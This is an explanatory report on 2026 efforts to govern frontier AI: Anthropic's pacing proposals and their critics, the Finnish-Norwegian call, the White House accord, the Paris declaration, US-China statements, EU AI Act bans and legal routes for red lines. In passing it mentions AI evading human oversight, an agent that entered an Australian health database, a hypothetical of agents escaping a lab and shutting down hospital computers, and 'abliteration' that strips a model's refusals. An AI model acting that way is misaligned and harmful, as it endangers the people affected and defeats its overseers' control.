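The two documents are only six weeks apart. The change may show that Anthropic listens to criticism, or that it asks for less in private than in public. The revised bill would help show which is true, because lawmakers vote on the bill's text rather than on an essay about it.

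### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, doubts that the industry should set its own limits. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for a slowdown. The company was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a market worth $30 trillion.

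A uniform slowdown tends to favour whoever is in front. If two companies are three months apart and both must wait 90 days between models, it is harder for the follower to catch up through a burst of quick improvements. New rules also cost a small developer a larger share of its income than a large one. But Anthropic's 14-day wait and pretraining delay apply only to Anthropic, and no company gains a commercial advantage by training its next model late.

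Karpf's objection supports taking the decisions away from Amodei more than it supports rejecting the slowdown. Amodei partly agrees. He told CBS that people should not feel that a few companies were doing whatever they liked, and his November proposals would have officials make the final decisions. It is less clear whether those officials would be independent, because they would depend on the companies for access, data and much of the expertise, at least in the early years.

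Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports Amodei's positions on state law and liability but attacks the reasoning behind them. Amodei writes that "with the right choices" people can make the risks of AI "very small", but Mowshowitz complains that he gives no argument for this. Mowshowitz concedes that good safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models, but considers this weak evidence about systems more capable than the people supervising them.

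Mowshowitz also questions the "race to the top". Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that candidates may name a practice mainly to fit in. His larger complaint is that Anthropic also pulls its rivals into a faster race to superintelligence, which is a bad trade if the safety standards at the "top" are still far too low. Amodei admits that leading speeds up the field and that a company can influence the others without leading, though less strongly, but he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the trade.

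Lifland would go much further than any of the companies. He supports the first three principles and the waiting period, though he wants it to be longer. He doubts the fifth principle, because holding back only the models that lack adequate safeguards requires someone to judge what is adequate, and the science of risk assessment is not yet good enough to do so. He would rather cap the amount of computing that companies may spend on AI research, which is easier to measure.

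He also wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a long international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because people would lose the benefits of AI, and because he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

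Their disagreement is largely about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Lifland thinks it needs many years of slowdown, which no American lead could cover. Even the extra year or two Amodei wants is probably more than the United States could take alone, given the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimated. A slowdown short of a stop would use up that lead more gradually, and tighter export controls might extend it, but Amodei would probably still need China's cooperation for the full year or two.

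## What governments have agreed so far

As of early December 2026, no government had accepted a binding limit on AI capabilities. Governments had published several texts about frontier AI since September, but most contained nothing a court could enforce. The main exception is European law, which bans particular uses of AI.

### The call from Finland and Norway

Finland and Norway launched the most widely supported of these texts on 21 September. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders write that AI must remain "under human direction, oversight and control". They make three requests:

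1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

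The first request is oddly addressed to companies, since only governments can make testing mandatory. It also concerns testing before release, so it might not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research.

The third request is the closest that a large group of governments has come to a red line. But the leaders name no thresholds, don't say who would declare that a model has crossed one, and mention no consequence except a meeting. The meeting might also come too late. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model's cyber abilities, so an institution that learned of the danger from that warning would have had 27 days to examine the evidence, gather the states and get them to agree on a response before the release.

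The idea of common thresholds is older than the new call. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from the EU and 27 countries, including the United States, issued a statement describing the AI abilities that worried them. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* lists evading human oversight and helping non-state groups develop chemical or biological weapons. More than two years later, governments still have no common thresholds, and the leaders behind the call are asking who might set them.

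The call's 22 original signatories came from 20 countries and included the president of the European Commission, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. By the end of the month more than 27 leaders had joined, and the call is still open to others. Supporters include Australia, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa.

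The United States and China did not sign, so the call lacks the support of the two governments with authority over nearly all the leading developers. Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed at the launch either. Miotti's plan relies on three places to control the supply of chips, and only one of them, the Netherlands, signed.

In July 2025 China became the first major power to formally propose an international institution, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, so its absence does not mean that it opposes one. The American government has been much more hostile to the idea, as Kratsios made clear to the Security Council in September 2025.

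### The White House accord

Eight days after the call, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a single page of text plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

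1. Controls inside the company monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

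Large companies guard against accounting fraud in much the same way. But American law requires listed companies to have independent audit committees, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. Financial auditors also work from detailed accounting rules, while the AI companies have only agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards exist, an auditor can check whether an AI company's controls work as the company intended, but has no common standard for judging whether the controls are good enough.

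The accord covers training as well as release, which the Finnish-Norwegian call does not clearly do. Its largest gap is that it never requires a company to stop because of a test result. A company could find a dangerous ability, report it to the board committee, improve its monitoring and carry on.

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding", which is not a legal category. American courts generally enforce a promise as a contract only if each side gives something in return, and agencies can punish a company only for breaking a law or regulation. Mascellino reports that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that skipped its audits would probably face criticism but no penalty.

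The promise could still have some legal effect, because companies are not allowed to deceive their customers or investors. If a company advertised that its models had passed independent audits when no auditor had seen them, regulators could punish it for the false claim. A company that openly gave up the audits would avoid this liability.

The signatories disagree about what comes next. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both can accept the wording because it mentions possible future laws without committing anyone to support one.

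### A declaration in Paris

On 9 November President Macron hosted another meeting, and the Élysée published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) that evening. The Dutch government published the same text as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). It lists nine countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral.

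Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, instead counted six countries and ten companies, so the exact membership is uncertain. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The Paris text is more specific than the Finnish-Norwegian call. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agree to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. They are more cautious about incident reports, and will only explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

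Developers also commit to building ways to shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". This resembles the shutdown example in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, except that the commitment covers only operations within the developer's control. That limit probably made it easier for Mistral, whose models anyone can download, to sign. The signatories acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", which means modifying such a model so that it no longer refuses requests, but propose no remedy.

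The text does not specify when a developer must use its shutdown mechanism. Stanciuc points out that the signatories set no shared risk limits, and reports that CeSIA, which helped to organise the Global Call, thinks the declaration is too weak. The criticism is fair, although a common format for test results would make it easier to set such limits later.

### What Washington and Beijing have written down

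Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. Their first meeting, in Beijing in May, ended without a signed agreement on AI, according to Stan (2026) in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that their officials had held a first dialogue on AI by late September. Xi then visited Washington, where he urged that AI stay under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

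The visit produced written statements from both governments. The American statement, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council published almost the same sentences with "AI" in place of "SI", as the passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

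An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For example, if AI agents escaped from an American lab and shut down hospital computers in China, American officials could quickly explain that it was an accident, before Chinese officials concluded that it was an attack. But the published text does not define an incident, require either side to report one, or set a deadline. Like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, the channel does not limit what either side may build.

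The US and Chinese presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails". It also reports that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The commentator Catherine Thorbecke reported that China's account called for the two countries to keep AI "always under human control".

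A day later Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

| Point | Who has stated it | Form |
|---|---|---|
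| A dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments, September | Written |
| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments, September | Written |
| Joint prevention of AI misuse | China, in its September account of what Xi told Trump | Written |
| AI "always under human control" | China, in its November account | Written |
| Some "joint guardrails" | Trump, November | Spoken |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent, November | Spoken |

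Only the first two rows show both governments publicly accepting the same thing in writing. The third row, from *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), and the fourth describe China's position but don't show that Trump accepted it.

Bessent's wording leaves unclear which decisions humans must make. He first mentioned "any military decisions" and then added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to the longer quotation in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026). If an officer approved a raid by 40 drones and software then picked each drone's target, a person would have been involved, but the software would still have chosen whom to attack. The first phrase might forbid this, while the second would allow it if the raid did not count as major. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to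 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The American term "Super Intelligence" adds to the confusion, because an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to use it for AI in general. If Bessent used it in that sense, his claim covers software that both armies already have. If the Chinese officials took it to mean AI far beyond human ability, they may have agreed to restrict only something that does not yet exist.

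An earlier understanding between the United States and China is narrower but better documented. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. This was a red line on a use of AI, but neither side offered the other a way to check compliance.

### What European law already bans

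The European Union's AI Act, unlike the declarations, has penalties. Its first bans have applied since February 2025. They cover, among other things:

- manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm
- exploiting people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or poverty
- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone
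- building face-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately
- reading emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious cases

Another ban took effect on 2 December 2026. According to the European Commission, it covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people. The amendment that added the ban, called the Digital Omnibus, also loosened the law. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review.

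A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the limit is €1.4 billion. For small companies, the limit is whichever amount is lower, so the maker of a nudification app with revenue of €2 million a year would risk at most €140,000. This is enough to ruin some app makers, but others might treat it as a business expense.

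All of these rules restrict what people do with AI or sell it for. A general image model is not illegal just because someone could use it to produce a forbidden picture. The EU has banned several uses that the Global Call lists as examples, including social scoring, but it has not banned self-improving AI or models that could help someone build a biological weapon. The Act also does not apply to military systems, so it does not cover nuclear launch decisions or autonomous weapons.

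The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. If necessary, the Commission can restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the European market. This compute threshold is the EU's nearest equivalent to a capability threshold, but a company outside Europe could still keep such a model for its own use or sell it elsewhere.

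The law will also reach beyond the EU's members. Havtil's *EU AI collaboration under the spotlight in Norway* notes that the Act is set to become Norwegian law too. (Havtil regulates safety in Norway's offshore industry.)

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU and has more members, opened a binding treaty on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires each country to assess for itself whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI, so it sets no common red line.

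### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

Negotiations on autonomous weapons show how slowly governments can move when they want a rule that covers everyone. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, countries at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules. The Science Diplomat, a news outlet, reports that experts have two years to prepare a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

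Even if the experts finish on time, the text will come 15 years after the talks began, and a binding version would still need ratification. At the rate METR has measured, the length of task that public AI models can handle would grow from 27 hours to about 2,700, or more than a year of full-time work, during the experts' two years alone. The trend may not last, but negotiators who set a fixed limit on such abilities would have to expect it to be out of date before their governments ratified it.

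Agreement on autonomous weapons is unusually hard to reach because armies are already buying them and the conference decides by consensus, which lets a single country block progress. Other methods have been faster. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its first bans applied less than four years later. The Digital Omnibus's nudification ban began to apply just over a year after the Omnibus was proposed. The Paris Declaration came only seven weeks after the Finnish-Norwegian call, but its signatories avoided the decisions that usually take diplomats years.

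### Four legal routes

In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026), Harold Koh, once the US State Department's chief lawyer, and Beatrice Walton argue that international lawyers should respond to technology executives' warnings with urgent legal efforts to regulate AI internationally. Governments have four main routes and could use several at once.

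| Route | What makes it binding | Likely time needed | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | International law, after ratification | Years | Whatever the treaty provides |
| Political declaration | Usually nothing | Weeks or months | Loss of reputation |
| Parallel national laws | Each country's own law | One to four years | Fines or prosecution at home |
| Existing duties | Law already in force | None | Claims against a state, where a court has jurisdiction |

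A treaty is the natural choice for a red line that needs foreign inspectors, because it can give them a right to enter. But treaties are hard to conclude. American ratification requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but a later president can usually abandon them just as easily. These obstacles partly explain why, as Scholefield and colleagues found in 2025, many international initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

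**A political declaration** does not need ratification because it creates no legal duty. Careful governments say so in the text. When Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November to share methods for testing AI, they wrote that their statement "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law" (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Such declarations can still be useful. The two countries' AI institutes can start exchanging test methods now, and a later treaty might need the same methods.

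Governments occasionally bind themselves without signing anything. In 1974 the International Court of Justice ruled that France had a legal duty to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because its president and ministers had publicly promised to do so. The Shenzhen talks are unlikely to have created a similar duty. A binding promise has to be clear and specific, and the speaker must intend to bind the country. Bessent was telling a television interviewer about a conversation, and China has not published the same commitment.

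**Parallel national laws** would let the United States and China impose the same limit without signing a treaty. For example, Congress could pass the waiting period that Amodei wants, but have it take effect only when China adopts an equivalent rule and lapse if China repeals that rule. This would suit two governments in an assurance game, since neither would be bound alone for long.

If the United States and China each wrote red lines into national law, their courts could punish their own companies for crossing them, which no declaration allows. But an American judge cannot send inspectors into a Chinese lab, and Chinese officials could ignore a Chinese law. To check compliance, the two governments would need a further agreement on inspections or would have to rely on intelligence gathering.

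**Existing legal duties** apply to AI without a new agreement. Just Security, a website on law and national security, notes that the rules on the use of force cover all weapons, whatever their technology. A government that used AI to launch an illegal attack could not justify it by arguing that no treaty mentioned AI.

Some of these duties also concern private companies. A binding Security Council resolution from 2004 requires every country to have effective laws against private groups making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. One could argue that a country breaks this rule if it lets a company sell a model that gives serious help with such weapons. If so, part of a proposed red line is already an obligation, though the resolution was not written with AI in mind.

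International law also forbids a state from knowingly letting others use its territory to harm another country's rights. This rule might apply to the AI agent that got into an Australian government health database, because the agent came from an American company. Australia would have to show that American officials knew or should have known of the danger and failed to take reasonable steps. It would probably also need American consent to bring the case to the International Court of Justice, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.
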